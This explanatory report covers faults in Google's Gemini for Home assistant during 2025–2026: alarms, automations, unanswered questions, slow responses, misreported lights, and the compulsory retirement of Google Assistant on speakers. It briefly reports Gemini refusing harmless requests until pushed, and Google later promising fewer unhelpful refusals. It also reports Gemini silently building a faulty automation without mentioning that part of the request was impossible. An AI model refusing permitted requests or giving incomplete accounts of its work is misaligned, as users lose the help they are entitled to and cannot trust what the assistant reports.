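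Google had worked on temperature units before. In November 2025 it fixed smart displays that ignored the user's choice of unit, in March 2026 it improved the detection of local weather units, and in June it announced that spoken and displayed forecasts would follow the preferred unit. Those changes were mostly about the weather, while the August one covered every temperature in the app, in voice commands and on Nest devices, so Google may have been fixing related faults one at a time rather than the same fault repeatedly. The problem didn't affect everyone, as Android Authority's reporter had never seen the app use Celsius by mistake.

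## Complaints about alarms, automations and simple questions

On 21 August, TechRadar described three complaints from Reddit. One was that alarms were unreliable, and another was that a user could not create or schedule automations for a thermostat. In the third, a user said they had reset a device four times and still could not get an answer from it about how long to cook a sweet potato.

T3 followed on 24 August with a sentence about alarms and lights. On 4 September ChannelNews gave a longer list that included device controls, and wrote that some tasks that had worked reliably with Google Assistant were now inconsistent. Neither outlet quoted a user. The August coverage therefore rests on three posts, which can't show how common a fault is. The posts are still worth following up because other people had reported the same kinds of fault before and Google had already tried to repair them.

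A Google Home outage began late on 17 August, and affected devices gave no response to voice commands until Google resolved it the next day, according to Android Authority's *Google Home devices should now be up and running again* (2026). Some of the anger may have come from the outage, although TechRadar wrote that users had been having their problems for a while.

### Alarms and timers

Google has had to fix faults in several of the steps an alarm requires: recognizing the time, working out whether the user means a.m. or p.m., storing the alarm, and ringing loudly enough at the right moment. Setting an alarm should be easier than switching off a lamp, because it doesn't depend on another manufacturer's servers.

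In April 2026 a Reddit user reported that a second-generation Nest Hub confirmed an alarm for 4 a.m. when asked at 1 p.m. to "set an alarm for 4" or to set one "in three hours". The alarm itself and the time on the screen were correct, according to Android Authority's *Nest Hub bug confuses it between AM-PM, but Google is on it* (2026), so the error was evidently only in the spoken reply. The same user's Nest Mini gave the correct reply. Google said that it had identified a fix.

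An alarm stored for the wrong half of the day is worse, because a 5 p.m. alarm set for 5 a.m. wakes the household and then fails to ring when someone needs it. Google seems to have had that problem too, since it announced on 5 May that it had "resolved issues with mixing up AM/PM when setting an alarm". It did not say how many alarms had been wrong, or whether the Nest Hub's spoken error was one of the issues.

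Google Assistant made this kind of mistake too. Android Authority's *Google Home's latest bug* (June 2025) reported that speakers and displays with the old assistant set an alarm for 12:30 p.m. when users asked for 12:30 a.m. Only the wording "zero zero thirty" seemed to work. Google later fixed the bug.

The fault closest in time to TechRadar's report lasted several days. Android Authority's *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm* (2026) describes devices that ignored requests such as an alarm for 8:30 a.m. Some users could still set alarms on the exact hour. Others had to ask for an alarm first and give the time when prompted, and one got around the problem by saying "Hey Google, hi" beforehand. On 25 August, Google acknowledged the reports and, a few hours later, announced a fix. The original poster confirmed that alarms worked again, and Android Authority set alarms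 successfully on several Nest speakers.

Google did not explain the cause. If a speaker can set an alarm for eight o'clock but not for half past, its microphones and alarm clock are probably working, and the fault is more likely in the software that interprets the requested time. Google Assistant had the same fault, as did a Lenovo display, so the cause was more likely a service that both assistants use than Gemini's language model.

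A user who sets some alarms on the hour and some at other times would reasonably call this hit-or-miss. The complaint of 21 August may have come from this fault, which Google repaired within days and which Google Assistant handled no better, but people had complained about alarms under Gemini before then. In April, TechRadar's *Should you upgrade to Gemini for Home?* cited a user whose Home Hub could no longer set alarms or control lights after the switch, although others in the same thread had got this working.

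More alarm trouble followed in the autumn. Schenck (2026), in *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs, with fixes for cameras*, reported that Google had corrected a fault that set the alarm volume to zero. An alarm with this fault could go off on time without waking the user. The same release addressed confusion between ordinary timers and sleep timers, which stop music or video after a set period. If music is playing, "Set a timer for 30 minutes" could mean either. Two weeks later, Keverenge reported that Google had also fixed rare cases where sleep timers were never set.

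Google changed alarms or timers in at least ten releases between March and mid-November 2026. The details for 5 August come from Android Authority's *Your Gemini for Home timers and alarms are getting smarter* (2026).

| Release in 2026 | Changes to alarms and timers |
|---|---|
| 2 March | More reliable and accurate commands |
| 17 March | Repairs to recurring alarms and to snoozing; several commands in one request |
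| 28 April | Faster setting and checking |
| 5 May | Repairs to mix-ups between a.m. and p.m. |
| 11 May | Faster setting, with better reliability overall |
| 27 May | Faster stopping and snoozing; better recognition of which timer the user means |
| 5 August | Support for the user's choice of 12-hour or 24-hour clock; more reliable answers about the time left |
| 2 September | Repairs for users who could not create or edit alarms |
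| 29 October | Repairs to alarm volume and to the confusion with sleep timers |
| 12 November | Faster setting, checking and cancelling; repairs to sleep timers |

### Automations

The thermostat complaint is harder to trace. The user could not create or schedule an automation, which suggests a problem with setting up the rule rather than running it. Between January and March 2026, Google added many actions to the app's manual editor, including closing blinds, docking a robot vacuum and setting a lamp's colour. None of them sets a thermostat, but the editor may already have been able to do that. If the user described the automation to Gemini instead, a language model had to write the rule. Scheduled and triggered actions were Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest category in *SMH-Bench*.

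Around Halloween 2025, the reviewer in SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* asked Gemini for an automation that would set the living room lamp to warm white and 30% brightness whenever the TV was on. Gemini created it with an error, because Google had dropped light colour from the new automation system and kept it only in automations that people had made earlier. Gemini did not mention the limitation. The reviewer scrapped the automation because its whole purpose was the warmer light.

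Here the model interpreted the request well enough but did not detect that part of it was impossible, and no later check stopped it from producing a faulty rule. On 2 February 2026 Google added an action for setting a light's colour, listing "warm white" as an example. At first the action worked only in the manual editor, so someone who described the same automation to "Help me create" still could not have used it.

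9to5Google's *Gemini for Home upgrade seemingly breaks some automations, but not for everyone* reported that, after the switch, some existing automations no longer started by voice or produced an error along the lines of "that device does not exist". Copying the old automation seemed to fix the error.

A 9to5Google reporter ran into a new problem after copying the standard bedtime routine to use the new editor. The reporter meant to delete the original, but Google did not allow users to delete its standard routines, and no other automation could use the phrase "good night" while the original existed. The copy therefore had the trigger "goodnight", as one word. The two spellings sound the same, but the software treated them as different phrases. As a result, Gemini wished the reporter sweet dreams but did not turn off the lights.

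Google removed the main obstacle on 17 February 2026, when it began letting users delete its pre-made routines. On 28 April it said it had refined how the system handles custom routines, so that they would run "without interference from other smart home commands". Google's example was "I'm home", which a model could also take for conversation. The wording suggests that Gemini had sometimes treated a trigger phrase as an ordinary request, much as it had taken the reporter's "goodnight" as a farewell and answered it.

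Some of the trouble with automations did not come from Gemini. Android Authority (2026) wrote in February that hundreds of Reddit users were still complaining about "Gemini, or Assistant, or both", including routines that would not run. In September, users reported trouble with Google Assistant routines attached to alarms in the Google Clock app, which could turn on the lights and play the news, for example, when the user dismissed the alarm. *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs affecting routines* (Keverenge, 2026) described routines that no longer started and an edit button that opened the Assistant settings instead of the routine editor. Some users restored the feature by uninstalling recent Google app updates, which suggests that an update had broken it, but this did not work for everyone. Google said it was working on a fix.

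By November Google had also added early-access tools, called Google Home MCP, that let personal AI agents create and change automations. These may suit people who already use such an agent, but they do little for someone who just wants the heating to come on at six.

### Simple questions

The question of how to cook a sweet potato requires no information about the user's home, and many cookbooks answer it. Almost any large language model could answer it from training alone, so if the assistant had no answer, missing knowledge is the least likely explanation.

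Gemini may have wrongly refused one user's request to play white noise. Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) reports that the user's speaker replied that it could only broadcast messages, then played the white noise after some encouragement.

Another possible cause is a filter that wrongly blocks harmless requests, such as one about a sweet potato. On 11 May Google said it had updated its safeguards so that adults could get more answers, including recipes for alcoholic drinks such as margaritas. It advised people who were not getting appropriate responses to check their parental controls and the setting that filters Gemini's answers.

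The cause could also have been a fault in the service behind the assistant. On 7 September, Android Authority's *Irritating Google Home bug refuses to answer your basic questions* (2026) reported that one speaker had suddenly stopped answering questions about recipes and other kitchen topics, while timers and sports scores still worked. Another user's display could define a federal holiday but could not list the federal holidays or say whether Columbus Day was one. More than one of these users still had Google Assistant, and Android Authority found no reports from users of Gemini for Home. These failures closely resemble the sweet potato complaint, but there is no evidence of a shared cause.

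Resetting the speaker was unlikely to help in any of these cases, though the user spent a good deal of effort on it. A reset erases settings on the device, which was probably working. Google's servers do most of the processing needed to answer a question.

Incomplete answers may be a more common weakness. On 27 May Google promised fuller answers on general topics, the weather and sport, with the most important facts first. Its examples included whether dogs can eat watermelon and how the Dow Jones was doing. A bare "yes" to the watermelon question would omit what the owner needs to know about the seeds and rind.

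Longer answers can be annoying too. When a writer for Android Authority asked for the score of Real Madrid's last game, Gemini gave it. Asked the same question about Barcelona, it described a thrilling match and listed the scorers before giving the score. The writer preferred Google Assistant's monotone but predictable answers and thought Google should set the format of some replies in advance. That would sacrifice some of a language model's flexibility, but a football score needs little of it.

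SlashGear's reviewer objected that Gemini could not give a source, when asked, for its answer to a question about food safety. Google Assistant used to name the website it took an answer from. Without a source, a user can't easily check even a complete answer.

Google kept working on questions and misunderstandings after August. Schenck reported in October that devices would stop saying they hadn't understood when nobody had spoken to them. In November, according to Keverenge, Google promised fewer unhelpful refusals of complex smart home commands, and Gemini became able to ask which device the user meant when several matched. Asking should prevent some wrong guesses, but it adds an extra exchange.

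### The release of 2 September

Google's next release after the August complaints dealt with one of the three subjects directly. The notes, which Droid Life reproduced in full, listed these changes:

- Gemini understands a wider range of commands for media and home devices, and can combine a media command with another command.
- Google repaired faults that had stopped some users from creating and editing alarms and lists.
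- The settings now make clear that Google Keep, the company's note-taking app, still works with the assistant.
- The Google Home app no longer shows automations that a user has marked as private in another company's app.
- The automation editor lists its triggers, conditions and actions in alphabetical order.

Google's examples of combined commands were "Turn off the lights and stop the music" and "Skip this song and turn on the backyard lights". Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*, wrote that such requests had previously led to a confused response or an error. But in May, Google had already advertised a single command that combined a podcast with lights and blinds. Either that feature had not worked well, or it worked only for starting something new. The second explanation is plausible because the September examples all involve music or video that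 is already playing.

In late August, users found that they could no longer add items to their Google Keep lists by voice. Google replied on 26 August that it had made "no change to Google Keep support" and was fixing "some UI issues", meaning problems with what appears on the screen. This reply was puzzling, according to Android Authority's *Google sounds like it's got a fix for those problems adding items* (2026), because the complaint was about adding items. Google then explained that there were two separate faults, and on 28 August it said that lists worked again, according to Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2026).

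Users had some reason to suspect that Google had removed the feature on purpose. In 2023 it had restricted other companies' list apps on Google Assistant, leaving Keep as the one that was supposed to go on working. The September settings change was an attempt to clear up the confusion.

The release made no changes specific to thermostat automations or cooking questions. Alphabetical order makes a thermostat action easier to find in the editor, but it doesn't help if the action is missing or the schedule doesn't run.

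### The charge of neglect

Critics accused Google of adding features while leaving the basics broken. That criticism fits the August update on its own but not Google's longer record. Google had worked on alarms or timers in six releases between March and May and again on 5 August. It had also restored or repaired parts of automations and promised fuller answers.

The same record does support the users' complaint that alarms kept going wrong. Google was still repairing them in September and October, so its work in the spring had not fixed them. Part of that earlier work was on speed, which doesn't help someone whose alarm doesn't ring. In several other entries Google promised better reliability without naming a fault, so outsiders can't tell whether the same problem came back. The faults it did name were mostly different (snoozing in March, a.m. and p.m. in May, silent alarms in October),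 but a user whose alarm fails for a new reason every few months will still say that alarms don't work.

Some of Google Home's unreliability also seems to predate Gemini. In late 2025, Android Authority wrote that the Google Home experience had been getting worse for over a year, and that complaints had peaked that July, before Gemini for Home arrived. It criticized Google's priorities, because the company had promised to fix the basics in the autumn and instead added new AI features on top of the old problems.

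TechRadar's headline quoted a complaint about "missing and broken features", which need different fixes. A missing feature, such as light colour in new automations in late 2025, is unavailable to everyone until Google builds or restores it. A broken feature can still work for some people or on some attempts. In April, for example, some users in a thread reported problems with alarms while others had no trouble.

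A missing feature and a broken one can look the same to the user. The Keep lists seemed to be gone but were only broken. The thermostat complaint could involve either, since the user may have looked for an option that the editor didn't offer or run into an error with one that it did. The sweet potato complaint is about a broken feature, because answering questions is one of the assistant's basic functions.

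### Google's response

Google's standing defence was that the assistant was unfinished. When it opened early access, Google told users that "there may be issues" and asked them to report them by saying "OK Google, send feedback". Kattukaran had gone further in October 2025, admitting that "we haven't always gotten it right" and promising to earn back users' trust.

Some early users soon said that Gemini did not complete requests as well as Google Assistant had. Android Authority reported that Google updated its FAQ with instructions for reporting such cases and wrote, "We want to know every time this happens". Two weeks after the first speakers switched to Gemini, Google's product lead for the new assistant, who signed as Mark, published a summary of the feedback. He quoted five favourable comments, including one that called it "a complete game changer", and said most people were asking when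 they would get it.

Google later made reporting easier. In February 2026 it let users press and hold an automation in the app to choose from a list of problems. From 11 May, smart displays showed thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons after most voice requests. Tapping a button is quicker than making a spoken report, but it doesn't explain what went wrong, and speakers without screens can't show the buttons. The buttons also work poorly for alarms that fail to ring, because users discover the failure hours after they could have tapped one.

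Kattukaran wrote to early-access users on 11 June 2026, in a message that Jetstream Blog's *New Google Home Speaker Launching the Third Week of June 2026* (2026) reproduced in full. He said that over 3.5 million people had opted in and that their feedback had helped produce more than 2,500 bug fixes and over 50 major feature updates. He thanked them for their criticism, wrote "I know our work is not done!", and said he and his team read all the feedback even if they could not answer every note.

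In September, ChannelNews cited this message as Google's acknowledgement that the transition was still in progress. The message came ten weeks before the August complaints and did not mention alarms or any other specific fault. The 2,500 fixes work out at about 11 a day since the first speakers changed over, but Kattukaran did not say how many concerned basic tasks or how many known faults remained.

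Google's replies to individual users were more specific. In late August, its representatives responded on Reddit about problems with alarms and Keep lists, and said within days that both worked again. A month later, when a user complained on Reddit about failed voice timers, Google asked for another voice feedback report.

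## Slow responses and lights that misreport or switch themselves on

Even when Gemini understands a request, a lamp can come on late or appear as disconnected in the Google Home app while it is working. A better language model would do little to fix either fault. Google worked on both through much of 2026, and users had similar trouble with their lights in mid-2025, before any speaker ran Gemini.

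### Where the delay comes from

Latency, the delay between the end of a spoken request and the response, begins with the software waiting for silence to determine that the user has finished. Shortening this wait speeds up every command but makes the software more likely to cut people off. Google's April change to account for talking speed was meant to reduce interruptions, but it could also shorten the wait for people who talk fast.

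The language model then adds its own delay. Models that reason more before acting tend to take longer, as GPT-5.1 did in *SimuHome*, so a more capable model can lengthen the wait. Something similar may have happened with notes and lists. On 13 April Google said it had added "more thinking capabilities" to these tasks, and on 8 June it promised that users could manage them "with less lag", though it did not connect the two changes.

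The command still has to reach the lamp, often through the manufacturer's servers. Google's technical documentation for manufacturers sets a target for those servers to acknowledge at least 90% of commands within 1,000 milliseconds. That allows up to a second on top of the time for speech and interpretation, and the slowest tenth of commands can take longer. The measurement ends when the servers reply, even if they reply only that the command is pending, so a manufacturer can meet the target even when the lamp is slow to change.

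Distance also adds to the delay. Google advises manufacturers to handle each request at the nearest data centre, because setting up a connection is often the slowest part of a long-distance exchange.

Control over the home network avoids some of this. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* that Google's October update let its hubs control Philips Hue lights locally through Matter, for people who already had a Hue bridge. Google said that other devices with a compatible Matter hub would respond faster too, and compared the result to "the feel of flipping a physical switch". The comparison suits a tap in the app better than a spoken command, which still has to be recognized and interpreted first.

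### Speed updates from March to November

Google announced faster responses in at least ten releases in 2026.

| Release in 2026 | What Google said would be faster | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | The most common smart home commands | Up to 40% |
| 13 April | Questions about the date and time | None |
| 28 April | Lights and plugs; also alarms, timers and reminders | Up to 1.5 seconds, for lights and plugs |
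| 11 May | Device commands; setting alarms and timers | None |
| 27 May | Everyday commands; stopping and snoozing alarms | None |
| 8 June | The whole assistant, especially notes and lists | None |
| 30 September | More of the common home, media, alarm and timer commands | None |
| 14 October | Matter devices under local control | None |
| 12 November | Timers, alarms and broadcasts | None |
| 25 November | Most common smart home commands | None |

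Both figures are maximums, and Google did not say how long a command took before or after either change. Some commands must have taken more than 1.5 seconds before the April change, since it saved up to that much. Google attributed the saving to better processing of commands and "home layouts", which suggests that part of the delay came from working through a household's rooms and devices. At first the improvement covered only English, French and Spanish, so people who gave commands in Japanese or Italian had to wait for it.

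With the maximum saving from each update, a command that took 4 seconds in February would have taken 2.4 seconds after the March update and 0.9 seconds after the April one. Google promised faster device commands again in May, September and November, so the savings in many homes were probably much smaller.

Google posted the notes for the September release overnight and then withdrew them, but *Google Home Gets 20+ Improvements in Big Update* (Kellen, 2026) reproduced them. The notes were back on Google's page by that afternoon, according to *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms* (Oberoi, 2026). Besides the speed improvements, Google said that Gemini would ignore fewer commands because of background conversation. For the first few seconds, a user can't tell an ignored command from a very slow one.

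The late-October release mostly addressed misunderstood commands. According to Schenck, Google improved the handling of requests to move music from one room to another and fixed commands to change the volume. The two November releases addressed speed again. *Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update* (Kellen, 2026) reproduces the second, in which Google said it had "fully rolled out" substantial performance improvements to device control.

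### Users who noticed the difference

Some users had noticed an improvement before that announcement. In *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, Steele (2026) described a Reddit thread started by a Nest Mini owner who had put off the switch but accepted it to stop the notifications. The owner had planned to set up a second home in the app so they could return to Google Assistant, but was impressed by how quickly Gemini turned lights on and off. Another user, with four Google Home Speakers and about 20 connected devices, said everything worked well.

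A third user, who had switched to Gemini the year before, said the devices had "gone back from unusable to usable" and credited an update from the previous week. Android Authority's Brady Snyder agreed that timers and light controls "suddenly feel snappy".

Others in the thread still complained of inconsistency and mistakes. Several suspected that Google had deliberately made Google Assistant worse so that people would switch. Google did remove features from the old assistant in 2024 and 2025, but that does not show that it deliberately slowed the remaining ones. If Google Assistant had become slower for any reason, someone who had just switched to Gemini would find it fast by comparison. That would not explain the reaction of the user who had already had Gemini for a year, so that user's report is more useful. Nobody in the article timed a command, but an improvement that users notice is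 probably worth having.

### Lost context and the word "stop"

The 25 November release also fixed two faults in how Gemini understood users. One was that it occasionally lost track of a conversation, so when a user said "turn off the living room lights" and then "turn them back on", the lights stayed off. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses*, thought this fix would make more difference to everyday life than the expressive bedtime stories Google introduced at the same time.

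The other fault made Gemini reply that nothing was playing when a user asked it to stop music or other media. Google did not give a cause. Gemini may have recognized the command but checked the wrong speaker or used an outdated record of what was playing.

The "stop" command had caused problems before. In May Google let users silence a spoken answer without stopping the music behind it. In October it fixed a fault in which Gemini interpreted "stop" as the end of a conversation and left an alarm, timer or song running. The software has to keep track of everything that is making a sound to work out which one the user wants to end.

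In November, Google also addressed part of an older criticism from SlashGear's reviewer, who had been unable to get Gemini to show the websites behind its answers. Users of supported smart displays can now tap "Sources" to see them when an answer comes from the web. The button doesn't help owners of speakers without a screen.

### Faults in lights and connections

Six faults between June 2025 and August 2026 show that the voice assistant and the app can behave differently. The first two occurred under Google Assistant.

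| Fault | What still worked | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: voice commands could not change the colour of lights | Colour controls in the app | A few days |
| July 2025: some lights ignored voice commands | The app, for most users | About a week |
| January 2026: the app showed working lights and switches as offline | Voice commands and manufacturers' own apps | Google gave no date |
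| April 2026: the app lost colour controls for some lights | Switching and dimming in the app | Fixed by 6 May |
| 11 August 2026: opening the iOS app turned lights on | The Android app and the web version | Less than a day |
| 17–18 August 2026: speakers and displays did not respond to speech | The phone app | About 12 hours for some users |

Android Authority's *Can't change smart light colors with Google Assistant?* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Google Assistant told users their lights were offline, although they could change the colours in the app. TechIssuesToday (2025) reported Google's fix the next day. Google Assistant was therefore wrongly reporting lights as unavailable before Gemini, although a language model can make the same error in new ways.

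The July fault was broader. Android Authority's *Google says it's working to fix voice commands for your smart lights* (2025) describes speakers that did not recognise groups of lights, turned off the wrong ones, or gave no reply. Google acknowledged the problem on 26 July. Three days later it began rolling out a fix for the ability to "target and control some lights", as Android Authority's *Google is rolling out a fix for Home smart light voice control* (2025) reported.

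The word "target" suggests that the software had trouble working out which lamps a request meant. Reconnecting the manufacturer's account, which makes Google fetch the list of devices again, restored control of the lights for some users but not others. Google Assistant also turned off the wrong lamps, and it did so without a language model, so the language model may not be the cause when a Gemini speaker makes the same mistake.

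In January 2026, the Google Home app wrongly showed lights, switches and outlets of every brand as offline, while cameras and speakers mostly looked normal, according to Android Authority's *Did Google Home just break your smart lights?* (2026). Schoon, in *Google Home will finally fix that annoying offline lights bug*, wrote that the false status usually cleared within 5 to 10 seconds of opening the app but lasted longer for some people. One user said the fault had come and gone for months, according to TechRadar's *Have your Google Home smart lights stopped working?*

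According to a PCMag report excerpted in APH Networks' *Lights Out for Google Smart Home Devices*, the "offline" devices still responded to voice commands through Gemini, so the assistant was working and the app was showing the wrong status. TechRadar, however, treated the fault as another setback for Gemini.

The cause may still have been on Google's servers. Android Authority wrote that Google had confirmed a "backend issue", a fault in the systems behind the app, but the statement it quoted said only that Google knew about the problem and was working on it. Restarting the app did not help, and T3's *Are your smart lights showing offline in Google Home?* reported that some automations had failed too, which a fault in the app's display alone would not normally cause.

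Google later corrected other errors of this kind. Until the 30 September release, some Matter switches did not appear offline when they were disconnected, the opposite of the January fault. Some bulbs also stayed faintly lit after a user slid the brightness to 0% in the app. The app now sends a command to switch them off. The colour controls that went missing in April were another problem with the app, according to Android Authority's *Google Home's RGB lighting controls should be back to normal now* (2026).

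Shortly after Google's 5 August release, some users' lights began switching themselves on. Android Authority's *A strange Google Home app bug is automatically switching on smart lights* (2026) reported on 11 August that opening the app on an iPhone or iPad turned on bulbs, dimmers and LED strips from Govee, Philips Hue, Tapo, Kasa and other brands. If users switched the lights off, they came back on seconds later. Some people disconnected their accounts or unplugged the lamps.

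About ten hours after that report, Android Authority's *Google Home's rogue smart light problem should now be fixed* (2026) reported that Google had fixed the problem, and the original poster confirmed the fix. Google did not explain the cause. Gemini could not have misheard a request, because nobody had spoken one. A fault at a single manufacturer is also unlikely, because so many brands were affected at once.

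A week later, during the outage of 17 and 18 August, voice control failed instead. Some smart displays hung on blank screens, but Android Authority could still control devices from the phone app. The outage also silenced an old Lenovo smart clock.

Controlling the same lamp in different ways can narrow down a fault. If the Google Home app works but voice commands don't, the lamp and its connection are probably fine. If only the manufacturer's app works, the problem could be with Google or with the link between the two companies. Since 28 April, the Google Home app has offered to renew an expired link from a device's controls, so users no longer have to guess that this is why a lamp appears offline.

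### Google Home Vitals

Google can show manufacturers where their servers are failing, but it can't repair those servers. In a November 2025 newsletter for developers, Google (2025) announced Google Home Vitals, a set of dashboards that measure the connections between its servers and a manufacturer's. Google told the public about the dashboards in April 2026, when it blamed hidden connection errors for many "offline" messages and slow responses.

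A type of device, such as a manufacturer's air conditioners, has to meet four conditions for a "GOOD" rating, according to Google's guide to the dashboard:

- At least 99.5% of the manufacturer's messages to Google succeed.
- At least 99.5% of Google's commands and status requests succeed.
- At least 90% of those commands and requests get a reply within 1,000 milliseconds.
- Google's stored record of the devices is at least 99.5% accurate.

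In the guide's example, an air conditioner responds to commands only 36 milliseconds slower than the target, but Google's record of its state is correct 77.43% of the time. The assistant could therefore tell the owner that the air conditioner is off when it is on.

Google's documentation shows how such records go wrong. In one sample log, a manufacturer last reported an outlet as on in March 2025, but a direct check in April 2026 found it off. In another, a light turned off on command, but the manufacturer never sent Google the new state. An automation that depends on either record may not run at the right time.

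At exactly the 99.5% target, a household that sends 20 commands a day through one manufacturer would see about one failure every ten days. But Google does not count certain errors as failures, including those for an offline device or an expired account link, so the household could see more errors than that. Google also gives no accuracy score for any hour with fewer than 100 samples, which could leave gaps in the scores for less common products.

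The Vitals dashboard would probably not have helped much with the January or 11 August faults, when devices from several brands malfunctioned at the same time. It is for manufacturers, and its score for their messages to Google excludes Google's internal errors.

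## The one-way switch and the speakers that lose features

A household that switches to Gemini for Home cannot return to Google Assistant, even if it then has trouble with alarms or lights. Households that haven't switched can keep Google Assistant only until August 2027. Faults in basic functions therefore cause more anger than they would in a product that people could try and abandon.

### One decision for the whole home

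According to Google's help page, the new assistant becomes available to everyone in the home immediately. All compatible speakers and displays switch, as does any compatible device the household adds later. A device that can't run Gemini yet will switch automatically once it becomes compatible.

A household therefore cannot try Gemini in the study and keep Google Assistant in the bedroom for the morning alarm. One person's decision to switch also changes the assistant for everyone else in the house. Anyone unsure which assistant they have can check the voice setting in the Google Home app. Google Assistant's voices are named after colours, such as "Red", while Gemini's have names such as "Pothos".

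Grush writes that the switch applies to an account, but Google describes it as a change to a home, and one person can have several homes in the app. The Gadgeteer's *Google Assistant Is Being Retired on Your Speakers* (2026) reported that some users had got Google Assistant back by creating a new home and moving their devices into it. If that works, the speakers can still run the old assistant, so hardware limits don't explain the ban on going back. Google has not approved the method, which presumably means setting up rooms and automations again. Users should also be able to try Gemini on a spare speaker in a separate home before switching their main home.

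*Poll* (Walker, 2026) collected some angry reactions from Android Authority's readers in November. One reader wanted Google to fix Gemini's shortcomings "BEFORE forcing everyone to change", although at least some of her examples seem to come from Gemini on her phone, which is a different product. Another used automations to replace voice commands that had stopped working. A third said Google Assistant could run a good-morning routine and Gemini could not.

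An Australian reader called the change a serious downgrade of devices that people had "paid a lot of money for" and a breach of consumer law. That is a customer's opinion rather than a legal ruling, but the complaint about money is understandable because people bought these speakers for what Google Assistant could do, and Google is changing that after the sale.

### When Google Assistant ends

Google is retiring the old assistant on phones and on speakers almost eleven months apart. The dates below include the Nest app, an older app for Nest devices, because Google announced the app's retirement together with the date for speakers.

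| Date | What Google retires |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2026 | Google Assistant on Android phones and tablets, and on watches, headphones and cars that depend on a phone |
| 25 January 2027 | The Nest app |
| 2 August 2027 | Google Assistant on speakers and smart displays |

Google expected the removal to take a few weeks from the September date. It covered Wear OS watches and cars using Android Auto, which runs from the driver's phone. Cars with Google's software built in kept Google Assistant. In the email to users, which Droid Life (2026) reproduced, Google said the changes applied only to mobile devices and their accessories, and that it had "separate plans" for speakers, displays and televisions.

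*Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google announced the cutoff date for these devices, 2 August 2027, in its Home and Nest forum on 20 November 2026. The switch to Gemini is optional until then. After that, Gemini will be the only Google voice assistant on these devices.

Google Assistant still had more than eleven months left on speakers, and Google had not yet announced a date for the switch, but some August coverage suggested that speakers would switch within weeks. On 21 August, TechRadar gave the September date for phones and watches and then wrote, "The same goes for smart home devices". It had been clearer on 5 August in *Google Assistant will shut down for good on Android and Wear OS*. Holt's (2026) headline, *Google Assistant will vanish from Android phones and connected devices in September*, could also mislead, since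 many people would count a speaker as a connected device. VietNamNet correctly reported that speakers and displays would keep Google Assistant for now.

The complaints about Gemini's alarms and cooking answers came from people who were already using Gemini, so a false deadline doesn't explain them. The deadline may have alarmed people who still had Google Assistant.

According to The Next Web, Google planned to retire Google Assistant on phones in late 2025 but delayed the change to improve Gemini. It could also delay retiring Assistant on speakers, though it has given no sign that it will.

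Some users need to act sooner because Google is retiring the Nest app. *Google Is Shutting Down the Nest App and Assistant on Speakers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that schedules and settings will carry over to the Google Home app, but custom video clips saved in the Nest app will not. Owners who want to keep those clips need to download them before 25 January. From 25 March 2027, Google plans to delete Nest accounts not moved to a Google Account.

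### Which speakers get which functions

| Device | What Google offers |
|---|---|
| Google Home Speaker (2026), Nest Audio, Nest Mini (2nd generation), Home Mini (1st generation) | All functions, including Gemini Live |
| Nest Hub (1st and 2nd generation), Nest Hub Max | All functions, including Gemini Live |
| Original Google Home, Google Home Max, Nest Wifi point | Most functions, but not Gemini Live |
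| Speakers from other manufacturers | Most functions promised, but not Gemini Live |

Gemini Live needs a paid subscription, so non-subscribers go without it whether they own the original Google Home or the newest speaker. They don't lose anything Google Assistant offered by going without it, because Gemini Live is a new function.

In June 2026 Google listed the first-generation Nest Hub and Home Mini among the devices without Gemini Live, but by August it had moved both to its list of fully supported devices. Grush says the three Google devices that still lack Gemini Live don't have good enough hardware.

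Google's own speakers and displays also need recent firmware, the software installed on the device. According to The Gadgeteer, a device that hasn't received the right update won't get the invitation to switch.

It is less clear what will happen to other manufacturers' devices. Google says Gemini will be available on "all devices", but Schenck expected to hear about problems with older ones. Faisal summarises the promise more narrowly, saying that every device Google supports today will keep working. Technology Newscasting's *Google cuts off third-party smart displays as Assistant support dwindles* (2023) reported that Google had stopped providing software updates for three displays from 2018: the Lenovo Smart Display, the JBL Link View and an LG model. Owners can't tell from Faisal's summary whether these displays still count as supported.

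### A home with two assistants

Grush had two of those three displays when he switched his household, and neither had received Gemini when he wrote about it on 3 December 2026. Some other owners of Lenovo displays had received it, as had some owners of Insignia devices. Grush called the rollout "inconsistent at best" and expected the United States to get most upgrades first.

His JBL Link View stayed on what he calls limited Google Assistant support. It could still control his smart home and handle other basic requests, but when he asked it to search for something or used broader Assistant functions, it said more often that it didn't understand. The household now has two assistants, so a question that works in one room may fail in another. Google had ended updates for this display years earlier, so some of its decline may be unrelated to the switch.

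Most of Grush's connected devices, including some very generic ones, carried over without trouble. One cheap smart plug stopped working. The switch to Gemini may have caused this, but the plug could also have broken or lost its link to the manufacturer's account.

Grush would switch now in a home with only Google's devices, because even the original Google Home had improved dramatically after the late-November updates. He advises owners of other brands to be more careful. His experience is limited to one household, but it is useful because he tried old equipment that Google's list describes only as "third-party speakers".

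A household with one old display in the spare room may not mind if it gets worse. Waiting to switch makes more sense if someone relies on a bedside display every morning. Google has said it will share more details before the August deadline, and such a household loses little by waiting until then.

### Sonos speakers

Google handled the Assistant software directly for many of its partners' devices, but Sonos, which makes wireless speakers, has its own features and commands. Grush warns that these can break completely when a household switches to Gemini. He expects Sonos speakers to get support eventually and advises owners to wait for official support before switching.

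The September change on phones also affected Sonos owners. Shaun O (2026), in *Google Assistant is Now Gemini*, told customers on behalf of Sonos that they could no longer set up Google Assistant on its speakers with an Android phone and would need an iPhone or iPad. He did not mention any plan to bring Gemini to Sonos speakers, and suggested Sonos Voice Control as an alternative. Two users replied that it doesn't support Swedish or Dutch.

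Only some Sonos speakers have Google Assistant. In the forum thread *GA not supported for Sonos Arc Ultra* (2025), the user Smilja listed the Arc, Beam, Move, One and Roam as the models that have it. The newer Arc Ultra never had it, so its owners have no built-in Google Assistant to lose.

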